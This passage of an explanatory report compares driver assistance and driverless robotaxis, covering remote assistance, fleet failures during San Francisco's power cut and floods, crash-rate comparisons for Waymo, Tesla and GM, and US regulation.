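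By October 2026 GM had begun testing on a closed track, according to EconoTimes (2026). Walford (2026) reported in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* that crossovers will get the system after the large SUVs and pickups. GM executives declined to name a price when Axios asked for its 2025 article *GM plans "eyes-off" self-driving car system in AI advancement*. Super Cruise then cost about $40 a month. The German experience suggests that the price will matter a great deal, although a system that works for most of a long drive is worth more than one for traffic jams.

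### China tests it under supervision

China is the other place where Level 3 is moving forward. In December 2025 its industry ministry conditionally approved two models, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. TechInsights (2026) describes the trials that followed as tightly regulated, low-speed and limited to a single lane, and as a step towards Level 4 rather than a commercial launch. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), the Arcfox cars have run since January on designated routes such as the expressway to Beijing's Daxing airport, and had covered more than 150,000 kilometres (about 93,000 miles) by 16 October. At Urmson's rate, human drivers would make roughly one crash-causing mistake over that distance, so even a perfect record would be weak evidence of safety, especially in snow.

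Even so, the programme is growing. 通信世界's *L3自动驾驶第二批准入试点进行中 从“个案破冰”到“体系验证* (2026) reported in October that a second batch of approvals was under way and that the ministry had promised to monitor cars on the road more closely. China introduced mandatory safety standards for Levels 3 and 4 in August, and Volkswagen has since obtained a permit to test Level 3 in Hefei, according to Global Times' *Volkswagen secures L3 testing permit as China-Germany auto innovation co-op grows* (2026). Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026), reporting on a conference speech by Changan's general manager, said the company expects to mass-produce Level 3 cars in 2027 and start commercial Level 4 operations in 2028.

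For now, buyers in China, like those in Germany, are getting Level 2. Xinhua cites a ministry official's figure that 70.5% of new passenger cars had it by July. According to S&P Global, China prohibits hands-free driving at both Level 2 and Level 3. Keeping hands on the wheel should make a takeover faster, but it also makes other activities awkward, and being free to do them was the reason to buy a Level 3 car.

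## What does a driverless taxi do when it cannot go on?

When a car with driver assistance or eyes-off driving cannot go on, the person in the driver's seat has to take over. A driverless taxi has nobody in that seat, and its passenger may not know how to drive. The company has to rely instead on software, remote staff and recovery crews, and in a storm it may have to take all its cars off the road.

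### From declining a trip to withdrawing the fleet

If rain is setting in when someone requests a ride across town, the company's software can decline the trip or choose a route that avoids flood-prone roads, as Waymo's maps have done since the San Antonio recall. Either choice causes little disruption and puts nobody at risk, but the company has to know about the problem before the car gets there.

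If the rain gets heavier during the ride, the car can slow down, which shortens its braking distance and gives its software more time to interpret the road. If it still has no acceptable way forward, it stops safely, preferably at the kerb and otherwise in its lane. *Smart Choices* (2023), by Motional, a robotaxi developer that tests in Las Vegas, gives two typical reasons for such a stop. Something may be blocking a sensor, or the car may be unable to get round an obstacle without breaking a traffic rule, such as by crossing a lane divider.

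A driverless taxi that cannot go on contacts remote assistance. If that does not get it moving, the company sends somebody to drive it away or tow it. That person has to get through the same rain and traffic that stopped the car, so a recovery can take far longer than a remote call. Cars without manual controls are harder to recover because nobody can get in and drive them away. Emergency crews in Austin trained to handle Tesla's Cybercab shortly before severe weather in September 2026 (Leh, 2026, *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*).

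The last step is to withdraw the fleet. The company stops accepting rides, lets cars finish their current trips where it can, and parks them or brings them back to depots. In *When snow or bugs shut down an entire robotaxi fleet* (4brad, 2019), the blogger Brad Templeton argued that companies would do this in snow that many people still drive through, because "we let individuals take risks we don't let companies take." Someone who needs to get to work may accept a higher risk of crashing, but a company that keeps running in dangerous snow takes that risk on behalf of thousands of customers.

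### What remote staff can and cannot do

A stopped Motional car sends its remote agents several possible manoeuvres, and an agent picks one or draws a new path on a screen. The agents do not steer or brake. The car rejects any suggestion that breaks its driving rules, such as mounting a kerb or cutting across a car park. Before it moves, it checks again that the path is clear, because a pedestrian may have stepped out. Motional wants the whole exchange to take seconds, so that passengers hardly notice, but says a tricky case may take a minute.

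Remote assistance works well when the car can detect everything around it but cannot interpret the scene. A person can see at a glance that a lorry is unloading and will not move, or that a line of cones closes a lane. Remote assistance is probably much less useful in snow and floods, because an agent cannot wipe slush off a lidar or feel how slippery the road is, and sees a flooded street through the same cameras as the software. In Atlanta, Waymo's agents twice reversed a taxi out of floodwater, but only after it had driven in.

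Getting a stopped car going again can also be difficult. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, examined this stage for privately owned driverless cars, whose remote operators would have much the same job. They list nearly 30 reasons for a safe stop, including flash ice, local fog, flooding and roadworks with unusual signs. The operator has to work out why the car stopped, check whether the cause has gone, look at the people inside and the traffic outside, and plan how the car will rejoin the road. Like Bainbridge's control-panel operators, remote operators may have to do this suddenly after hours with little to do. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes likely, though they expect fewer as operators gain experience.

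European rules contain little about what happens after a driverless car stops. Under the EU regulation, a fully automated car may leave its safe stop only after its own checks or a person confirm that the cause is gone. Read literally, this would keep a car stopped by heavy snow in place until the snow ends or somebody tows it away. Germany requires the remote operator to review the manoeuvres the car proposes, and to suggest another if the car requests one. In Switzerland, only a driver on the spot may move a car that cannot get going by itself.

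Companies disclose little about how many remote staff they have. At a hearing in San Francisco on 2 March 2026, Waymo declined to give city supervisors the ratio of remote staff to cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, reported from the same hearing that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It is unclear whether that was the number on duty at once or the whole staff. If all 70 were on duty at once, there was one for every 54 cars in the fleet that Waymo recalled that spring. If 70 was the whole staff, working 40-hour weeks to cover day and night, about 17 would have been on duty at a time, or roughly one for every 220 cars.

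According to a comment under Koopman's essay on remote drivers, a webinar participant said that companies in China have more than ten cars per remote supervisor. This is hearsay, and a supervisor who watches cars continuously does a different job from an assistant who answers calls.

### Is the remote worker driving?

In that essay, Koopman argues that no company will remove people from driverless fleets completely this decade, and probably not in the next. Companies can only reduce how often they need human help and make that help safe. He sets out five challenges:

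1. The car must detect, very reliably, that it is facing something its training did not prepare it for.
2. It must respond to that situation without creating a new danger.
3. It must ask for help whenever safety calls for it, even if this makes the company's efficiency figures look worse. The company also needs enough staff to handle a sudden surge in requests, which Koopman numbers 3A.
4. The person who helps must have enough time and information to understand what is going on.
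5. The company must describe accurately what part its remote workers play in safety.

The industry replies that the car does the driving and the person only advises, a position Motional states explicitly. This answers much of the fourth challenge, because the car has already stopped by the time an agent looks at the scene. The agent does not have to take control of a moving car in ten seconds, as an eyes-off driver might. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo also points to an audit by TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, which found that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry best practice.

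Koopman's counterexample is a Waymo in San Francisco that relied on a remote assistant to tell it the colour of a traffic light. The assistant said the light was green when it was red. The car entered the intersection, which led to a mishap involving a crossing vehicle that had right of way. Nobody was seriously injured. Koopman argues that someone whose input can directly cause a mishap is driving in a practical sense, even if the company calls the job assistance.

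Both sides are partly right. The car kept control of its steering and brakes, and could presumably still have braked for a pedestrian. But a car that needs help identifying the colour of a light cannot use its own reading of that light to check the answer. The car can protect itself against an unsafe path much more easily than against a wrong fact. Missy Cummings, a robotics specialist at George Mason University whom Zipper quotes, argues that a company that says its cars are safe should also say how much "human babysitting" they get.

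### Why a stopped car is not always safe

A safe stop removes the danger of driving on, but it may leave the car in a live lane, in rising water or in front of a fire engine.

The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023 was different because the car stopped and then moved. According to Zipper, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed beneath a Cruise taxi. The taxi then rolled 20 feet to the kerb with the woman pinned under it. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible because it clears the lane, and Koopman describes the movement as intended to make the scene safer. Here it was the wrong response because the woman was under the car, which the software had not recognised.

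The case involves Koopman's first three challenges. The car did not detect how unusual its situation was, so it chose a routine manoeuvre, which it made without waiting for remote help. A remote worker with a view of the woman could have told the car to stay still. Zipper thinks a human driver would probably have stopped at once.

Cruise later changed its software so that a car stays stopped after this kind of collision. It paid the woman about $10 million, and California regulators fined the company after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about the crash.

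### San Francisco's power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the traffic lights went out, as did mobile networks in places, and that Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the city.

The software treated a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant that the way was clear, a precaution from Waymo's early days. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. As the power cut continued, requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars waited at intersections for a reply and added to the traffic already building.

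*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each in the area affected by the outage. SFCTA describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it appears to have counted stoppages as cars. Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., which averages about two stoppages per car.

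Staff or emergency crews had to retrieve a car by hand in at least 63 cases, and city responders moved at least two cars. At least three Waymos got in the way of emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo was accurate when it told the state regulator in January that this happened in a "small number of instances", as reported in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), but a 40-minute ambulance delay can be fatal.

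The city's emergency managers also struggled to reach Waymo. They called its hotline for first responders 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, got through to a Waymo executive almost immediately.

Waymo suspended service that evening and sent its cars back to depots in waves. It told the supervisors that it had not done so earlier because its protocol was to get passengers to their destinations and the power company's estimates for restoring service had been too optimistic. Rides resumed a day later, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

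Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He also called it "entirely foreseeable", according to the trade news site Smart Cities Dive. The evidence supports both claims. Most of the cars' responses were cautious and reasonable, but Waymo had too few people to answer hundreds of cars at once.

Waymo responded mainly by trying to reduce the number of requests. It began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. By March it had also given hotline dispatchers more training and set up a system to put the most urgent problems first. It would not tell the supervisors when it would have more staff.

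Having the cars ask for help less often is cheaper than hiring more remote staff, and it also works when the mobile network fails. But it removes a human check that Waymo had added for safety. This is the trade-off in Koopman's third challenge. The change is an improvement only if the cars are nearly always right about dark intersections without asking. Their record of more than 7,000 crossings is encouraging, though remote staff had confirmed some of them.

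### The floods of November 2026

A storm flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Water came out of manholes on Oak Street and covered two lanes. Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* that at about 10:20 a.m. a Waymo stopped in front of the water and blocked one of the few passable lanes. Other Waymos apparently stalled on the same street.

Stopping for water that might be too deep was better than slowing down and driving in, as the San Antonio car had done. But the Oak Street car stopped in a bad place. A person at the wheel could have turned round, or at least moved out of the way.

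Elsewhere in the city, a passenger named Edward Frazer posted that he had been in a Waymo for an hour and a half on a trip from North Beach to Mission Bay, a few miles away. The car had pulled over more than ten times, and Frazer could no longer reach customer support, he guessed because too many people were calling. Each stop may have been safe, but together they left him stuck in a car during a flood.

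Waymo paused rides in San Francisco, on the Peninsula and in the South Bay shortly after 11 a.m., according to Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026). The company said it had tracked the storm for hours and reduced its fleet before stopping completely. The service was still down at 3 p.m., and another car was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents.

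Waymo suspended its whole Bay Area service before the next storm arrived, at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, citing forecasts of severe rain, unusually high tides and public safety advice, ABC News reported. The city had asked people to avoid unnecessary travel, so a taxi service was probably less useful than usual that week. Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that the pause had no end date.

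The company had therefore suspended service earlier each time. In December 2025 it did so after hours of trouble, on 18 November 2026 within about 40 minutes of the Oak Street blockage, and on 23 November in advance. Suspending earlier makes the service safer and reduces the burden on the city, but makes it less dependable for passengers. Templeton suggested several ways to help stranded customers, including paying for human-driven rides, standby drivers who could plug a steering wheel into the cars, and free public transport tickets. Most of these work only if the weather still allows someone else to drive.

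### Why a storm is worse than scattered faults

A driverless fleet can handle many small problems if they come at different times. Suppose a company runs 3,000 cars, and each needs two minutes of remote help every four hours. That is 6,000 minutes of work every 240 minutes, which keeps 25 staff busy on average. If the requests are independent, the number of busy staff varies by about five either way, so a team of 50, or one person for every 60 cars, would almost never all be busy at once. That ratio is close to Waymo's if its 70 assistants were all on duty together.

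Suppose a storm stops 900 of the cars at once, and each needs five minutes of help. That is 4,500 minutes of work, or 90 minutes for all 50 staff. The average car would wait more than 40 minutes before anybody looked at it. The other 2,100 cars, perhaps in other cities, would still need their usual help, which would occupy about 17 of the staff.

| Staff available for the storm | Time to help all 900 cars |
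|---|---|
| 50, with no other work | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 32 or 33, while the rest help other cars | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| 50, if every car gets stuck twice | 3 hours |
| 450 | 10 minutes |

To clear the cars in ten minutes, the company would need nine times its normal staff, most of whom would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. These figures are invented, but San Francisco's power cut followed a similar pattern. If each of its 1,593 stoppages had needed five minutes of help, spread evenly over the 11 hours from noon, about 12 people could have handled them, but the evening peak overwhelmed Waymo.

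Delays can also grow because cars waiting for help block traffic, including other driverless cars, which may then ask for help too. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut. Staff who answer requests one at a time may get to the car at the back of the line first, when only the one at the front can move, and recovery crews on the road have the same problem.

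Heavy traffic, like bad weather, can stop many driverless cars at once. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed a tow, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). An earthquake would be far more serious, because ambulances would need the same streets and the mobile network might be down. Matthew Wansley, a law professor quoted by Smart Cities Dive, wants emergency managers to check in advance whether companies could cope.

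A larger fleet helps if its cars are spread across many cities. A company with 20,000 cars and the same ratio of staff to cars would have about 333 people on duty. Roughly half of them would normally be free, and they could help the 900 cars in about 26 minutes. Parking cars early helps even more, since each parked car is one fewer to rescue. Neither measure would help much in a sudden flood that cut off the network, because the cars would then have to find a sensible place to stop by themselves, which the car on Oak Street did not do.

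### The work a private car gives its owner

If the same storm stopped 900 private cars with driver assistance, their drivers could all respond at once, and fewer empty cars would probably block the city's fire engines.

Driver assistance still needs human labour. An owner who drives 12,000 miles a year at an average of 30 miles an hour spends 400 hours at the wheel and, at Level 2, has to watch the road for all of them. At the rate in the example, a driverless taxi would need about three hours and 20 minutes of remote help over the same 400 hours, though that figure leaves out the depots, cleaning and recovery crews that the taxi company also pays for. Level 2 does not add to the owner's 400 hours, which they would have spent driving anyway, but it saves much less human time than the taxi does.

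The owner also decides whether to set out in the storm, scrapes the ice off the sensors, pays for the tow and lives with the consequences of a bad judgement. Some judgements will be bad, so a city with no driverless taxis would still have to rescue people from floods. At about 10:35 on the morning of the November floods, San Francisco's firefighters had to rescue two people stranded in their cars at Alemany and Bayshore boulevards, Barmann reported.

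A carmaker avoids the cost of remote staff and recovery only as long as the owner has to act as the fallback. Kröger and Brettin describe remote operators for private cars that no longer rely on a driver, and expect outside help to be indispensable at least in the early years. If GM or Tesla sold cars that let their owners sleep, it would need people to respond when those cars stopped. With a million such cars, each driven an average of one hour a day and needing help at the same rate of two minutes every four hours of driving, it would need an average of about 350 people working at any time, and several times that number on the evening of a snowstorm.

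## Which approach has the better safety record?

Waymo's driverless taxis have the better-documented safety record. On city streets in mild climates, they have had far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and researchers working for insurers have found similar results. Nobody has published comparable evidence for driver assistance, partly because its effect is hard to separate from the driver's and partly because carmakers disclose less. Neither approach has a measured record in snow, floods or roadworks, the conditions on which the case for a human fallback depends.

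### Waymo and the average driver

Waymo regularly publishes a comparison between its cars and human drivers, using the crash reports it must file with NHTSA. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The intervals in the table are calculated from the number of crashes and treat the human rate as exactly known.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
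|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The last row is based on three Waymo crashes, where average drivers would have had about 58. The figure in the first row has been stable for years. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) recounts that Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes over the company's first 7.1 million miles. Their latest peer-reviewed comparison, published in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

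To build the human benchmark, Waymo uses police-reported crashes and traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and excluding freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because dense areas have higher crash rates. It also raises the injury crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would fall to about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%.

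The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is reasonable for measuring how Waymo's cars affect safety in today's traffic, but the benchmark doesn't show how they compare with a sober, attentive driver.

Car age matters less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study in which the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving the latest generation of cars. This implies that newer cars had perhaps 15% to 20% fewer claims than the average car, which is far too little to explain Waymo's lead.

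### Checks from outside the company

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, repeated the comparison with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars between 2021 and 2024. They judged that only 22% were crashes a reasonable person would, or might, have reported to the police, so a raw count of driverless crashes is a poor guide to safety.

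Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers had 4.06 per million on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower (interval 68% to 89%). The institute made its own judgements, but Waymo wrote the crash reports and supplied the mileage.

The two comparisons use very different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the institute's is 1.27. Waymo's covers the dense districts where its taxis work and includes an adjustment for unreported crashes, while the institute's also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas and has no such adjustment. Even against the lower benchmark, Waymo's injury crash rate in the city was about three-quarters lower. Its rate for crashes of all severities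 there was only 35% lower. In Austin its rate was 3% higher than that of human drivers, but it had only two crashes there.

About half of the Waymos in the institute's crashes were empty, so nobody inside them could be hurt. Some 19% of the crashes with an empty Waymo involved a known or possible injury, compared with 45% of those in which the Waymo had passengers. If every Waymo had carried passengers and the 45% rate had applied to all the crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would shrink from 81% to roughly 74%. Airbag crashes provide a check on this effect, because Waymo's cars deploy airbags whether or not anyone is inside, and these crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes.

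Jang compared types of crash instead of crash rates, so the analysis could include companies that don't publish their mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, a driverless car ran into another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle ran into it. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang found no sign, in how the cars were moving at impact, that driverless cars brake in ways that make others more likely to hit them from behind. However, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes is smallest, at 48%, for front-to-rear collisions, which make up about half of its injury crashes.

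### Tesla's robotaxis

Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other companies, and Tesla's early record was much worse. Fortune (2026) counted 14 robotaxi crashes in Austin in an estimated 800,000 miles up to mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla estimates that the average driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the taxis crashed about four times as often. Fortune rated them eight times worse when compared with an NHTSA estimate of one crash every 500,000 miles.

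The multiple of eight is almost certainly too high. The 500,000-mile figure is close to the total miles Americans drive divided by the number of crashes, but most crashes involve more than one vehicle. According to figures Waymo gives to warn against this mistake, the average vehicle is in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles. About 60% of crashes that only damage property also go unreported. Correcting for both would reduce the multiple to between two and three.

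A comparison with Waymo avoids some of these difficulties, because both companies report to NHTSA. Teoh and colleagues counted 372 driverless Waymo crashes of any size, or one every 134,000 miles, when the rules required companies to report even the slightest contact. Tesla's taxis crashed more than twice as often. The comparison is rough, because it rests on 14 Tesla crashes in one city and the institute had already removed Waymo incidents that were not really crashes. Still, Waymo had the lower crash rate without the human safety monitor that rode in every Tesla taxi, at least until November 2025, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*.

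Later reports are more encouraging but limited. Tesla reported two incidents involving its robotaxis between mid-June and mid-July 2026, and in both a human driver had hit a stopped or parked Tesla (Alvarez, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*). The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months, according to Loynds (2026) in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* explains that four happened at about 8 km/h or less while the cars were operating as driverless taxis, and that the two that caused injuries happened in trials at higher speeds with a test driver. The Cybercab's crash rate cannot be calculated without separate mileage figures.

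### Driver assistance in insurance records

IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), have studied driver assistance by comparing cars of the same model with and without it, which largely removes the effects of car age and design. CleanTechnica (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles. Adding adaptive cruise control, or Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, which also centres the car in its lane, brought no further reduction.

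HLDI's claims come from insurers that cover 85% of America's private passenger vehicles, but they do not record whether the feature was switched on or what kind of road the car was on. Automotive Fleet points out that the many claims for low-speed bumps could hide a benefit on fast roads. If owners used the feature for a tenth of their miles and it halved their crashes on those miles, total claims would fall by 5% at most, and probably less, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

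Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore looked only at front-to-rear and lane-departure crashes, the types that driver assistance ought to prevent, using police reports from 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She found no additional benefit either. David Harkey, the institute's president, concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (IIHS (2024)).

That verdict fits the cars Cicchino studied better than it fits today's. The other group was BMWs from model years 2013 to 2017, according to Automotive Dive, and their systems did far less than Super Cruise or FSD. Tesla's older Autopilot on the Model S did slightly better. HLDI found fewer collision claims with the feature but no other benefit (IIHS).

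These studies are better suited to the argument about a human fallback in one respect: unlike every other comparison, they count all of a car's crashes, including those that happen after the owner has switched the feature off because of snow. On that measure, cars with early driver assistance were about as safe as the same cars without it.

### What Tesla and GM claim

Tesla has said that cars using FSD are seven or ten times safer than human drivers. In June 2026 Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims, drawing on a Reuters investigation. Their letter, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), lists four problems:

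- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which include many milder ones.
- It compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older on average.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system had been on within the last five seconds. NHTSA's reporting rules use 30 seconds.
- It relies on data that cars transmit automatically, so a crash that destroys the transmitter may be missing.

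Under the five-second rule, if a driver notices FSD mishandling a patch of fog, takes the wheel and crashes six seconds later, the crash would count as one under human control. The length of the window makes little difference if such cases are rare, but only Tesla has the data to show how common they are.

The letter does not estimate how much the figures would change if Tesla corrected them. Newer cars alone could hardly explain a sevenfold advantage, since they account for a difference of only 15% to 20% in Swiss Re's claims. The mismatch between counting crashes by airbag deployment and counting them by towing could matter much more.

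A rough calculation suggests that supervised FSD is doing fairly well. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog critical of Tesla, counts 414 airbag crashes off the highway with Tesla's driver assistance engaged between January and September 2026, and estimates that 42% of FSD miles are off the highway. If owners averaged 29 million FSD miles a day, as they did in the spring, that is about 0.12 airbag crashes per million miles off the highway. Waymo's rate is 0.29 counting crashes where an airbag deployed in any vehicle, and 0.05 counting only those where Waymo's own airbags deployed. The rates for human drivers in its cities are 1.61 and 1.06 respectively.

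The Tesla figure covers a car and an attentive owner together, often on quiet suburban roads where human drivers also crash less. A more useful comparison would be with the same owners on the same roads with the feature off. The Motorhead blog says the number of airbag crashes has more than doubled in a year, which it considers faster than the growth in miles.

GM claims 545 million Super Cruise miles without a reported crash attributed to the technology, but the cars must have been in crashes over that distance. At the national rate of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, the total would be about 1,800 vehicles. Even if motorways were ten times safer than average, other drivers would have hit some of GM's cars. The claim depends on the word "attributed", because GM could blame the driver for almost any crash that an alert person would have avoided.

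### Why deaths are hard to compare

Deaths are too rare to show quickly which approach is safer. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, its chance of driving *N* miles without a death is about e^(−*rN*). That chance falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. So if a fleet drives *N* miles without a death, we can be 95% confident only that its death rate is below about 3/*N* per mile.

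American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, which gives 275 million miles without a death. At the 2024 rate of 1.20 the distance is 250 million, and at 1.3 it would be about 230 million. Every death along the way raises the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
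| 3 | 711 million |

In 2016, driving 275 million miles looked out of reach. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars running day and night would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. Waymo was adding roughly 17 million driverless miles a month in the first half of 2026, so it must have passed that total in July.

Reaching that distance does not settle the matter, because Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough to analyse deaths separately. According to the institute, human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles off the freeways, so Teoh and colleagues would have expected only one in the 50 million miles they studied. They found none. By June 2026 the expected number was six, and Waymo had at most three among the cases it could classify. Average drivers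 would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance.

Measuring a death rate takes much more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an estimate accurate to within 20% would need 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human death rate. Tesla's owners have driven further than that with FSD, but the public data on driver assistance still don't allow a comparison, because Tesla redacts its crash reports and NHTSA collects no mileage.

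Public data allow only a crude estimate. Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, its highest monthly figure, and seven people died in four of them (Lambert 2026, *Tesla's record month*). At 29 million miles a day, FSD covered about 900 million miles that month, which gives 0.8 deaths per 100 million miles. The true rate was probably lower, because some of the crashes involved Autopilot, whose miles are not in the total. The estimate is below the national rate of 1.20, but newer cars and easier driving conditions could account for much of the difference.

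### The missing miles

None of these studies gives a crash rate for rain, snow, fog or roadworks. Waymo says that the cities in its comparison have no appreciable snowfall, so neither its own data nor the human data cover driving in snow. Phoenix and Los Angeles account for 59% of the miles. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, where Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed lanes. Because the comparison counts only collisions, it would have missed those incidents even if it had included freeways, and it would also miss a taxi that blocks an ambulance.

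Teoh and colleagues come closest to a breakdown by weather. Two of Waymo's 64 crashes (3%) happened on wet roads, compared with 4.9% of the human drivers' crashes. These are shares of crashes, not crash rates, because nobody records how many miles people drive in the wet. Jang also cites an older study by Abdel-Aty and Ding, which matched 2,100 crashes of automated cars with human crashes in similar circumstances. Automated cars did better in most settings, but their crashes at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as frequent as human drivers'. That study mixed driver assistance with driverless cars, so it is weak evidence of which approach copes better with poor light.

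A fleet that stops for storms removes its most dangerous hours from its statistics, while human drivers' crashes in the same storms stay in the benchmark. The effect on Waymo's record so far is small. If the institute had dropped every wet-road crash from the human benchmark, the human rate would have fallen by about 5%, and Waymo's advantage would have shrunk from 68% to 67%. In Denver or Toronto, where snow causes a larger share of crashes, the same practice could exaggerate a fleet's safety advantage much more.

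Driver assistance benefits from a similar omission. If an owner switches FSD off when snow begins and crashes ten minutes later, neither Tesla nor NHTSA counts the crash against FSD. The insurance studies do count it, but they don't distinguish crashes in snow from crashes in clear weather.

Comparing injury crashes in snow would take driverless cars far fewer miles than comparing deaths. Human drivers in the institute's cities had 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet could show that it was no worse by driving about two million miles in snow without an injury crash. A fleet of 200 cars, each covering 150 miles a day, would need 67 snowy days, probably more than one Denver winter. Snow probably raises the human rate, in which case fewer miles would be enough. But to work out that rate, researchers would first have to estimate how far people drive in snow, because police reports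 record road conditions only after a crash.

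## Who oversees each approach, and who is liable?

The driver is the main supervisor of a Level 2 car. If the car drifts towards a barrier, the driver corrects it, and usually no official hears about it. A driverless taxi has no driver to do this, so oversight falls mainly to public authorities, which monitor the company through permits and crash reports and can take its cars off the road.

Regulators still need to oversee a company that puts a human driver in its automated cars. In March 2018 an automated test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The safety driver had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. Bryant Walker Smith and Matthew Wansley, both law professors, argue in *Regulating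 Robotaxis* that regulators might have prevented the crash by asking Uber how it kept its safety drivers alert.

### Federal rules in the United States

Carmakers in the United States certify their own cars as meeting the federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and lights. No federal official approves a car before it goes on sale, and no federal standard covers how well software drives. Tesla can therefore sell FSD, and Waymo can install its system in a Jaguar, without showing NHTSA how either handles fog. Most robotaxis on American roads meet the existing standards and need no special permission, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

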